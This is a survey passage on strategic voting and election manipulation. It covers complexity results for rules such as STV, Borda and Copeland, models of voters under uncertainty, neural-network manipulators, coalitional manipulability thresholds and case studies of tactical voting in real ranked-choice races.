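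Voters who look for the best lie after each poll may never stop changing their ballots. Under Copeland, suppose two voters have the true rankings a b c and c b a, and each poll shows who wins each pairwise contest. At first all the contests are tied and a wins. The second voter moves b up, and b wins. The first voter moves b down, and a wins again. The second voter then moves b back down, and c wins. The first voter moves b back up, which returns both ballots to where they started, and the cycle repeats.

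Endriss and colleagues show that if polls reveal only the winner, the winner under Copeland and maximin eventually stops changing. No voter risks raising her last choice or weakening the leader, because her last choice might be just behind the leader. A new winner must therefore do at least as well as the old one. Voting also settles under scoring rules if each voter picks the safe lie that changes her ballot least. The electorate is more stable when voters have less information, even though a voter can still find a safe lie under all these rules except veto.

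### From weighted coalitions to a single uncertain voter

A voter who considers some results more likely than others can compare ballots by their chances of electing her target. In the 2007 paper that gave the fast search for STV, Conitzer and colleagues also showed that computing these chances can be NP-hard even with three candidates, in cases where her problem would be easy if she knew all the other votes.

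The proof starts from partition, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. For example, 3, 2 and 1 can be split this way because 3 = 2 + 1, but 4, 1 and 1 cannot.

For the numbers 3, 2 and 1, the proof gives an STV election with three candidates, a, b and the target t. The manipulator knows 82 ballots:

- 34 voters cast b t a.
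- 24 voters cast a b t.
- 24 voters cast t a b.

The other 24 voters form three blocs of 12, 8 and 4, each four times the size of its corresponding number. All members of a bloc cast the same ballot. She considers all six rankings equally likely for each bloc, and the blocs decide independently.

Candidate t can win only if b drops out first. If a drops out first, at least 24 ballots pass to b, which then has more than half of the votes. So a and t must both stay ahead of b, which has at least 34 votes. The blocs' 24 votes come in multiples of four, so a and t need exactly 12 each. This happens only if the bloc of 12 ranks one of them first and the other two blocs rank the other first. Then b drops out with 34 votes against 36 for each of the others, its ballots pass to t, and t beats a by 70 votes to 36. The probability of this is 2/27, or about 7 per cent.

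If the numbers were 4, 1 and 1, the blocs would have 16, 4 and 4 members, no such split would exist, and t could never win. The manipulator must therefore solve the partition problem to know whether t has any chance of winning.

Conitzer and colleagues obtained this election in three steps:

1. They began with a coalition whose three members have votes of weight 6, 4 and 2 and know all the other ballots, which number 17, 12 and 12. The members can elect t exactly when the numbers can be split evenly.
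2. They replaced each member with a voter whose ballot is random. A random ballot may turn out to be any ballot the member could have chosen, so t has a chance of winning exactly when the coalition could have elected t.
3. They replaced each weighted vote with a bloc of equal votes that always agree, and multiplied all the numbers so that one more voter, the manipulator, can't change whether t wins. Here it is enough to double them.

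The same steps work for Borda, veto and plurality with runoff when there are three candidates, and for maximin when there are four. For Copeland with four candidates, the last step is different, and the manipulator replaces a coalition member whose vote has weight 1. Plurality isn't included because a coalition under that rule only has to vote for its target.

The converse is false, because a rule can be easy for coalitions to manipulate even when winning chances are hard to compute. Under approval voting, each voter approves as many candidates as she likes and the candidate with the most approvals wins, so a coalition does best by approving only its target. But suppose each of several blocs approves either a or b with equal probability, and t has one approval more than half of the blocs' total. Then t wins only if the blocs' votes split evenly, so deciding whether t has any chance of winning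 is again the partition problem.

### How much protection does this uncertainty give?

In the STV election above, the manipulator's ballot doesn't affect whether t wins, so computing t's chances doesn't help her choose a ballot. Conitzer and colleagues recognised this problem and sketched a reply. Suppose one ballot guarantees that an acceptable candidate wins, while with another, either t or someone she dislikes may win. To choose between them, she has to know whether t's chance is large enough to be worth the risk. They didn't work this argument out in full.

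The NP-hard question is also only whether t's chance is above zero. With 60 blocs and only one way to split them evenly, t's chance would be about 5 in 10^29, and hardly any voter would care about the difference between that and zero. A voter who is content with an estimate to within a percentage point or two can simulate the election a few thousand times for each of her six ballots.

Finally, the blocs have to be enormous. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the proof works only if the input gives each bloc's size as a binary number, so that a bloc of a billion voters takes about 30 digits to write down. If the input lists every voter separately, the proof fails, because the manipulator can add the blocs one at a time and keep a list of the totals that a and t may have reached. In an electorate of ten million, a bloc total can take at most about ten million values, so a computer can solve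 the partition problem for these blocs quickly. Beliefs of this kind may still be hard to handle when there are many candidates, but the theorem gives little protection to real electorates with few candidates.

### Results close to the poll

Most people who read a poll believe it is roughly right. In 2014, Meir, Lev and Rosenschein proposed a theory for such voters, called local dominance. As Surugue and Destercke describe it, a voter considers possible every set of scores within some distance *r* of the published scores. The distance can be, for example, the number of votes one would have to add or remove to get from one set to the other. She changes her vote if the new vote never gives her a worse result within this range and sometimes gives her a better one.

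Suppose a poll of 100 voters in a plurality election shows 40 votes for a, 39 for b and 21 for c. One of c's votes is the manipulator's, and she truly ranks c first, b second and a last. Should she switch to b?

| Distance *r* | What she considers possible | Her decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the published scores. Switching brings b level with a, and a wins the tie. | stay with c |
| 1 to 19 | Candidates a and b may be level before she switches, so her vote can elect b. Candidate c can't win. | switch to b |
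| 20 or more | Candidate c may be one vote ahead of both rivals, and switching would then cost c the election. | stay with c |

A small-party supporter votes truthfully if she trusts the poll completely or hardly at all, though for opposite reasons. If her trust is in between, she votes for another party. Under the earlier definition, this lie counted as safe only if she knew more than half of the ballots.

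According to Surugue and Destercke, Meir's *Plurality Voting under Uncertainty* (2014) shows that voters who behave this way and take turns changing their votes eventually stop, whatever their levels of uncertainty and starting ballots.

Surugue and Destercke replace the single distance with several ranges, each with its own weight. For example, a voter might give a weight of 0.5 to the scores within distance 1 of the poll, 0.3 to those within distance 2 and 0.2 to those within distance 3. This describes more than a set, because some results count more than others, but less than a probability distribution, because she doesn't divide each weight among the scores in the range. She can then compare two votes in several ways:

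- A pessimist takes the worst change in each range and averages these using the weights. She switches if this average isn't negative and the corresponding average of the best changes is positive.
- Another voter mixes the worst and best averages, as described in the previous section.
- A third spreads each weight evenly over the scores in its range and computes an ordinary expected gain.

Pessimists always stop changing their votes eventually, as do voters who give more than half of the weight to the worst average, provided that they give less weight to ranges further from the poll. Voters who use the expected gain may never stop. In an example with ten voters and four candidates, two voters switch back and forth forever.

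The pessimist's problem is also computationally easy under plurality. If only polynomially many ranges have a weight, she can use the flow algorithm for dominating manipulations. The optimist's problem, weak manipulation, is easy too. Surugue and Destercke argue that any criterion involving the expected gain is #P-hard, because the voter has to consider every possible completion of the ballots.

They make this point in a remark without a full proof, and it needs some qualification, because taking every case into account doesn't require listing them all. For the ranges around a published poll, a program can go through the candidates one at a time and count how many sets of scores lie at each total distance from the poll. The difficulty is more plausible when the uncertainty comes from many partly known ballots with many candidates.

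### Neural networks that learn to vote strategically

Lu and colleagues combined information sets with probabilities in 2012. A voter who has probabilities for all the profiles could estimate the value of each ballot by sampling. She would draw random profiles, discard those that don't match the poll, and average each ballot's results over the rest. Sampling works well if the poll only ranks the candidates by their number of first places, since there are few possible rankings. If the poll gives the margin of every pairwise contest, almost no random profile will match it. With six candidates there are 15 margins, and with eleven voters each margin can take twelve values.

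Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, trained neural networks to choose ballots instead. They trained more than 100,000 networks of 26 sizes on elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. The input consisted of one voter's numerical values for the candidates and one of six summaries of the truthful ballots:

- the number of first places for each candidate
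- the order of the candidates by first places
- the margin of each pairwise contest
- the order of these margins by size
- the winner of each pairwise contest
- the winner or winners of the election.

The researchers trained a network by rewarding it for choosing a ballot that would have been best with full information. The network assigned a probability to every possible ballot (720 with six candidates) and cast the most probable one. The researchers measured its average gain over truthful voting as a share of the difference in value between the voter's favourite and least favourite candidates. For comparison, they calculated the gain of an ideal manipulator who sees every ballot and always picks the best reply.

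They tested eight rules. Six are familiar: plurality, Borda, Black's rule, Nanson's rule, maximin (which they call Minimax) and instant-runoff voting, in a version that considers every way of breaking a tie for last place. The others are Stable Voting and Split Cycle. Split Cycle removes the narrowest victory from every cycle of majorities, and every candidate left undefeated wins. If there are several winners, a random draw picks one.

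The researchers generated the elections in three ways. In the uniform model, each voter's value for each candidate is random. In the Mallows model, voters' rankings vary around a common ranking. In the spatial model, voters and candidates are points on a plane, and voters prefer closer candidates.

In the uniform and Mallows models, large enough networks given only the winner of each pairwise contest learned to gain by manipulating under all eight rules. The exact margins added little, except under Borda and Black's rule, which partly relies on Borda. Information about voters' first choices helped under plurality, but with six candidates it was almost useless under any other rule.

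Borda was easy to manipulate, and even smaller networks could learn to do it. Maximin and Split Cycle were the most resistant rules overall. In the spatial model, even the best networks failed to gain under maximin, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule. Instant-runoff voting gave an ideal manipulator more opportunities than some other rules, but the networks exploited it poorly. Networks that knew only the truthful winners achieved 30 to 40 per cent of the ideal gain under instant-runoff voting, and almost nothing or a loss under maximin and Split Cycle.

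As the number of candidates rose from three to six, an ideal manipulator gained more, but the networks achieved a smaller share of that gain. Stable Voting was almost safe from manipulation with 11 voters but less so with 10, because with an even number of voters two candidates can tie exactly, which gives a single ballot more influence.

Nanson's rule is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow, but the networks learned to gain by manipulating it in two of the three models. These elections had so few candidates that the networks' difficulty came from missing information. NP-hardness results for fully known ballots don't measure that difficulty.

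A rule that the networks failed to manipulate may still be manipulable with a better strategy. Voting truthfully always gives a gain of zero, so the networks' losses under some rules show a weakness in the training. The networks learned to pick the ballot most likely to be the best one, which can be worse on average than a truthful ballot if it occasionally backfires badly. Each network also worked only for a fixed number of voters and candidates, and the method becomes infeasible with more than six candidates because the number of possible ballots grows too fast.

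*Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs* (2026) trains one network as a voting rule and another as a strategic voter, to find rules that withstand manipulation. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) present a test of whether language models can find a profitable lie from a description of an election. The test consists of 600 elections under plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant-runoff voting and Copeland. The model is given all the other ballots, and a program checks its answer by trying every possible ballot. The paper gives baseline figures but no results for any language model.

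## Do these results protect real elections?

In a large election, a voter doesn't know the other ballots, and her own will almost certainly not decide the result. Bartholdi and colleagues were aware of such problems and ended their 1989 paper with five objections to their own interpretation of the results and a reply to each.

### The objections of 1989

| Objection | Reply in 1989 | What later work found |
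|---|---|---|
| Voters never have complete information. | A protection should assume the strongest attacker. | Hard rules stay hard with less information, but easy rules may become hard too. |
| Few of all possible elections may be manipulable. | True, but the impossibility theorems don't say how many either. | For a single voter, the share tends to zero as the electorate grows. |
| Few real elections may be manipulable. | True. Real elections may also be too small or too regular to be hard, which only experiments can show. | Programs solve nearly all the cases that researchers have taken from real ballots. |
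| Heuristics may work even on NP-complete problems. | True, and finding them would weaken the result. | Researchers found several. |
| The theorems matter because they show that voters have reason to lie, which calls for game theory. | Hardness weakens this reason for using game theory. | Game theorists kept studying voting, mostly under easy rules. |

The reply about information justifies assuming full knowledge only for the hardness results. *Bayesian Vote Manipulation* (2012) argues that studies showing manipulation to be easy make the same assumption, so they may exaggerate the danger.

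The search for heuristics extended beyond STV. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) reports that Walsh also tested coalitions with weighted votes under veto. He found hard cases only when the votes were highly correlated and the election was "hung", and a single uncorrelated voter made them easy again.

The reply on game theory is now the least convincing. Plurality is easy to manipulate, so hardness gives no reason to ignore how its voters respond to one another. Conitzer and Walsh say the main difficulty is that there are too many equilibria, situations where nobody gains by changing only her own ballot. If everyone expects a race between two candidates, voting for a third is pointless, and those two could be any pair. If voters instead vote one after another and know each other's preferences, only one candidate can win in equilibrium, but for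 some preferences that candidate is a clearly bad choice.

### The chance that one ballot decides

Suppose *n* other people vote on two candidates, *n* is even, and each votes for a with probability *p*, independently of the rest. One more ballot decides the election if the others split evenly. For large *n*, the probability of this is about

> √(2/(π*n*)) × (4*p*(1 − *p*))^(*n*/2).

If *p* is itself uncertain, the probability is about f(1/2)/*n*, where f(1/2) is the probability density of *p* at one half. With a million other voters, the result depends heavily on what we assume about a's support:

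| Support for a | Chance that one ballot decides |
|---|---|
| exactly 50 per cent | 1 in 1,250 |
| exactly 51 per cent | about 1 in 10^90 |
| expected to be 51 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 points | 1 in 57,000 |

The last row is the most realistic, because nobody knows a candidate's support exactly before an election. With more candidates, a lie helps only if there is a tie between candidates whose order the lie can change to the voter's advantage. *The Impact of a Coalition* lists proofs by Slinko that, with random votes, a single voter's chance of being able to manipulate falls at least as fast as 1/√*n* under rules such as Bucklin and plurality with runoff. In simulations in *The probability of casting a pivotal vote*, a ballot is about as likely to be decisive under instant-runoff voting as under plurality.

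A voter in an electorate of a million can therefore assume that lying on her ballot won't help her, and she will almost always be right, whether the rule is easy or NP-complete to manipulate. Even in the rare election where her ballot matters, her problem usually lacks the feature that makes it hard. *The Strategy of Single Transferable Vote* (Carrasco, McLennan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single ballot can hardly ever change two rounds of the same large STV election. If it can change just one round, she only has to compare two sequences of eliminations. The proof that manipulating STV is NP-complete relies on a ballot that can change many rounds.

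### Two manipulators

Several rules that are computationally easy for one voter to manipulate become hard for two, because the two have to divide their points between the rivals. Suppose four voters cast b c d a, b d c a, d c b a and a c b d in a Borda election with alphabetical tie-breaking, and two allies want a to win. Candidates a, b, c and d have 3, 8, 7 and 6 points from the four votes. If both allies rank a first, a has 9 points, so for a to win, their ballots can give b at most 1 point, c at most 2 and d at most 3.

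The sorting method for scoring rules fills in the first ally's ballot as a d c b. All three rivals then have 8 points and can each gain only one more without beating a, but the second ballot has to give one of them 2. The method fails, although the ballots a c d b and a d b c would succeed, since they bring all four candidates to 9 points and a wins the tie.

Davies et al. and Betzler et al. proved in 2011 that finding such a combination is NP-complete for Borda when there are many candidates. Conitzer and Walsh also list maximin and Black's rule as easy for one manipulator and hard for two. The first proof of such a jump in difficulty was for Copeland, but it doesn't cover the version in which a tie counts half a point. Conitzer and Walsh list that version as easy for coalitions.

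These results give little protection against large groups, because a campaign that can organise 500 voters can usually find the few more that a fast algorithm may need. Under Borda, if 500 people can elect a candidate, 501 can do it with the simple sorting method. For any scoring rule, another fast algorithm needs at most *m* − 2 extra people, where *m* is the number of candidates.

### How often can a coalition succeed?

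One or two voters cannot sway a large election, so researchers have measured how often a group of any size could change the result. They call a profile coalitionally manipulable if some voters who all prefer another candidate to the winner could elect that candidate by changing their ballots while everyone else votes truthfully.

Suppose five voters rank three candidates b, a, c, four rank them a, c, b, and two rank them c, a, b. Under plurality b wins, but the two supporters of c can elect a, whom they prefer to b, by voting for a. Under instant-runoff voting c is eliminated, a beats b by 6 votes to 5, and no group of voters can get a result it prefers by voting differently.

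Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, explains such cases by the presence of a super Condorcet winner. This is a candidate who has more than 1/*k* of the first places in every group of *k* candidates (two or more) that includes them, once all other candidates are deleted from the ballots. In the example, a meets this condition, with 4 of 11 first places among all three candidates, 6 of 11 against b and 9 of 11 against c.

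No coalition can defeat such a candidate, w, under instant-runoff voting. Suppose a coalition wants to elect d instead. Its members all prefer d to w, so while d is in the race, the voters who put w first are all outside the coalition and don't change their ballots. With *k* candidates left, w therefore still has more than 1/*k* of the votes and can't be last. So if d reaches the final, w does too, and wins it.

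Durand studies how often this happens with a simple random model. Each voter casts one fixed ranking with probability θ and a random ballot otherwise. Among any *k* candidates, the one highest in the fixed ranking has an expected share of θ + (1 − θ)/*k* of first places, which exceeds 1/*k* whenever θ is above zero. Even with a slight common preference, the chance that a coalition can manipulate instant-runoff voting tends to zero as the number of voters grows.

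Plurality needs a much stronger common preference to resist manipulation. The leader has θ + (1 − θ)/*m* of the votes, and (1 − θ)/2 of the voters prefer any given rival to the leader. Those voters can elect the rival by all voting for it unless θ is at least (*m* − 2)/(3*m* − 2), which is 3/13 with five candidates.

Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, finds such a threshold for all the standard rules that use rankings. In a large electorate, coalitions almost always succeed below the threshold and almost never above it. The table lists the thresholds for five candidates alongside the complexity results for voters who know all the other ballots.

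| Rule | One manipulator | Two manipulators | Threshold for θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | NP-complete | NP-complete | 0 |
| Plurality with runoff | easy | easy | 0.09 |
| Maximin | easy | NP-complete | 0.14 |
| Schulze | easy | easy | 0.14 |
| Ranked pairs | NP-complete | NP-complete | 0.14 |
| Nanson, Baldwin | NP-complete | NP-complete | 0.20 |
| Plurality | easy | easy | 0.23 |
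| Black | easy | NP-complete | 0.25 |
| Copeland | easy | NP-complete, except where a tie counts half a point | 0.25 |
| Bucklin | easy | easy | 0.38 |
| Borda | easy | NP-complete | 0.50 |
| Veto | easy | easy | 1 |

Durand then tested these predictions on two collections of ballots. One has 11,215 profiles based on Netflix ratings, with 3 to 11 candidates and up to 91,880 voters. The other has 10,044 profiles based on political elections collected by FairVote, an American organisation, with up to 299,107 voters. With five candidates, the order of the rules in both collections closely matched the thresholds, except for Bucklin and Coombs, which repeatedly removes the candidate with the most last places.

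On the Netflix profiles, coalitions could manipulate instant-runoff voting in fewer than 12 per cent of cases for every number of candidates. Manipulating ranked pairs is NP-complete for a single voter, while manipulating Schulze is easy even for coalitions, yet with five or more candidates their manipulation rates differed by less than half a percentage point in both collections. Nanson's and Baldwin's rules are also NP-complete to manipulate, but with more than three candidates, coalitions could manipulate them more often than maximin, which is easy for one voter to manipulate. So a rule can be computationally hard to manipulate and still be manipulable more often than an easy one. Instant-runoff voting is both computationally hard to manipulate and rarely manipulable, but the argument about super Condorcet winners does not involve computation and would hold even if P equalled NP.

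NP-hardness also did little to slow down the computer in these tests. Durand's program had to decide whether any coalition could manipulate the election, and for almost all rules it left very few profiles undecided. The exceptions were Copeland, with about 4 per cent undecided on the FairVote profiles, and Dodgson, with about 5 per cent in both collections.

The political data provide less evidence than the number of profiles suggests, because Durand produced all 10,044 by varying 162 elections and filled in incomplete rankings at random. The measure also assumes that a coalition knows all the ballots, coordinates perfectly and meets no resistance from other voters. A high rate means that some group often had an opportunity to manipulate the election, but it does not show that such groups form.

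### What does a lie gain?

In *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, Eggers and Nowacki measured how much individual voters who are unsure of the result can expect to gain by voting strategically. They used the preferences of about 220,000 people from 160 election surveys. For each person, they calculated how much the best ballot would improve on the truthful one, averaged over the results that person might expect. They also varied how precise the expectations were and how many others voted strategically.

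When voters had fairly precise expectations and few others voted strategically, the average gain from strategic voting was about five times higher under plurality than under instant-runoff voting. The gap grew when voters knew less or when more of them voted strategically. But when voters had precise expectations and everyone else was truthful, a larger share of voters could gain under instant-runoff voting than under plurality, though their gains were smaller.

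The 2026 paper *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* asks how many extra copies of her truthful ballot a voter would need to do at least as well as with her best lie. It calls the largest number needed in any election the rule's manipulation leverage. For example, suppose thirteen people vote on four candidates:

- The manipulator's true ranking is a b c d.
- One voter casts d a b c.
- Three voters cast b c d a.
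- Three voters cast c d a b.
- Five voters cast d c b a.

If the manipulator votes truthfully, candidate d wins under both Borda and instant-runoff voting. If she instead casts c a b d, c wins under both rules, and she prefers c to d. Under Borda, d's truthful lead over c is only 27 points to 26, so two more copies of her truthful ballot would also elect c. Under instant-runoff voting, she would need twelve copies to guarantee a result at least as good under any tie-breaking order.

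The leverage of Borda with *m* candidates is *m* − 2 for any number of voters. Suppose a voter can elect x by lying. Her false ballot puts x at most *m* − 1 points ahead of any other candidate. Her truthful ballot already puts x at least one point ahead of every candidate she likes less, and each extra copy of it adds at least one more point, so *m* − 2 copies raise that lead to at least *m* − 1.

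| Rule | Leverage | With 1,001 voters and 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | *m* − 2 | 8 |
| Plurality | (*n* − 1)/2, rounded up | 500 |
| Maximin | about (*m* − 2)*n*/(*m* − 1) | about 890 |
| Instant-runoff voting, Black | *n* − 1 | 1,000 |
| Veto | unlimited | unlimited |

Here *n* includes the manipulator. Under veto, a truthful ballot gives a point to each of the voter's two favourites, so adding truthful copies never separates them, but a single untruthful ballot can. The paper also proves that if a rule treats voters alike and any candidate can win under it, the rule cannot guarantee a leverage below *m* − 2 for every number of voters.

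This ranking almost reverses Durand's. Borda has the lowest leverage but one of the highest thresholds, while instant-runoff voting has a very high leverage and the lowest threshold. The rankings differ because leverage concerns the election in which a lie is most effective, however rare that election is, while Durand counts how often any coalition has an opportunity to manipulate. Leverage is more useful to a voter who can either lie or drive her neighbours to the polls, but an election official worried about organised strategic voting should care more about frequency.

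### What campaigns advise

Candidates in ranked elections often ask their supporters to rank an ally next. *Optimal Strategies in Ranked Choice Voting* (Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson, 2024) gives two examples from New York. Two candidates in a Harlem race, hoping to push out a third, asked voters to rank them both, and five candidates for a council seat in Upper Manhattan endorsed one another. Voters who follow this advice can still rank their favourite first, and under instant-runoff voting their lower rankings can't hurt that candidate, because they count only after the candidate is eliminated.

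Australian parties have handed out how-to-vote cards that tell supporters how to fill in the ballot tactically. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* mentions that some of the parties' own voters punished them for it.

The 2020 race for San Francisco's District 7 supervisor shows how hard it is to give good tactical advice. With three candidates left, Engardio had 14,119 votes, Melgar 11,652 and Nguyen 10,855. Nguyen was eliminated, and Melgar beat Engardio by 18,561 to 16,370. Deshpande and colleagues calculate that Engardio needed 2,192 more first-place votes to win, but that 798 more for Nguyen would also have made Engardio win, because Melgar would have been eliminated instead.

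Engardio's campaign could have asked its own supporters to lie. On the same ballots, 3,316 voters ranked Engardio first, Nguyen second and Melgar third. If 797, 803 or 2,467 of them had swapped their first two choices, there would have been a tie.

| Supporters who swap | Winner |
|---|---|
| up to 796 | Melgar |
| 798 to 802 | Engardio |
| 804 to 2,466 | Nguyen |
| 2,468 or more | Melgar |

The plan works only if the campaign recruits between 798 and 802 people. No poll is that accurate, and no campaign controls its supporters that closely. Still, these voters can't lose by trying, since they prefer Nguyen to Melgar. Slinko and White introduced the term "safe strategic vote" for such a ballot, which never makes the outcome worse for those who cast it, however many others follow the advice. The same advice could elect Nguyen against the wishes of the 5,237 supporters who ranked Melgar second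 and Nguyen last. Conitzer and Walsh report polynomial-time algorithms for finding safe strategic votes under *k*-approval, Bucklin and Borda.

Deshpande and colleagues found a similar opportunity in a poll for the 2024 Republican presidential primary. If the poll was exactly right, the way for DeSantis or Ramaswamy to overtake Haley with the fewest added votes was to add votes for Christie. Their program found the best strategies in 21 seconds instead of an estimated 1,186 days because it first removed candidates who could not affect the result. They also proved that, when the state of the race is uncertain, the only added votes certain to help a candidate are those that rank that candidate first.

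*Simpler Than You Think* (2026) applies this method to 110 American elections: 54 in New York City, 52 in Alaska and four in Portland. As long as the added ballots stayed below 20 per cent of the vote, the way for a candidate to win with the fewest added ballots was always to add support for that candidate rather than for a rival. The study adds ballots but doesn't change existing ones, so it doesn't show that voters could never gain by lying. It does suggest that races like the one in San Francisco are uncommon, and that a campaign will rarely make a mistake by asking voters to rank its candidate first.

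### Committees and software agents

A single voter has the most influence in a small group. If ten other people vote on two equally popular candidates, they tie about 25 per cent of the time. Committee members also often know one another's views, so full information is a more reasonable assumption there. But small groups rarely produce computationally hard problems, which need many options and a fair number of voters, as when a large panel ranks sixty grant proposals. Walsh's search took only a few seconds on average even for random STV elections of about that size.

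Shareholders' meetings and some parliaments use weighted votes, which can give one person a real chance to decide a large vote. If a shareholder or party leader must cast all their votes for the same ranking, Greedy-Manipulation still works under the rules that satisfy its two conditions, because the weight only multiplies the effect of the ballot. Several weighted voters who cooperate have a harder task. Under veto with three candidates, they may have to split the total weight of their last places evenly between two rivals. This is the partition problem again, so it is hard only if the weights are very large.

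Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang argued in 2007 that computational complexity is an especially reasonable measure of difficulty when the voters are computer programs. A person may not bother to look for a beneficial insincere vote, even if a laptop could find one in a second, but a program can look for one in every election. Programs may also vote on far more options than people do, such as all possible schedules for a set of machines, and they may have access to one another's ballots. But with only 20 options, such a program could find a manipulation quickly even under STV.
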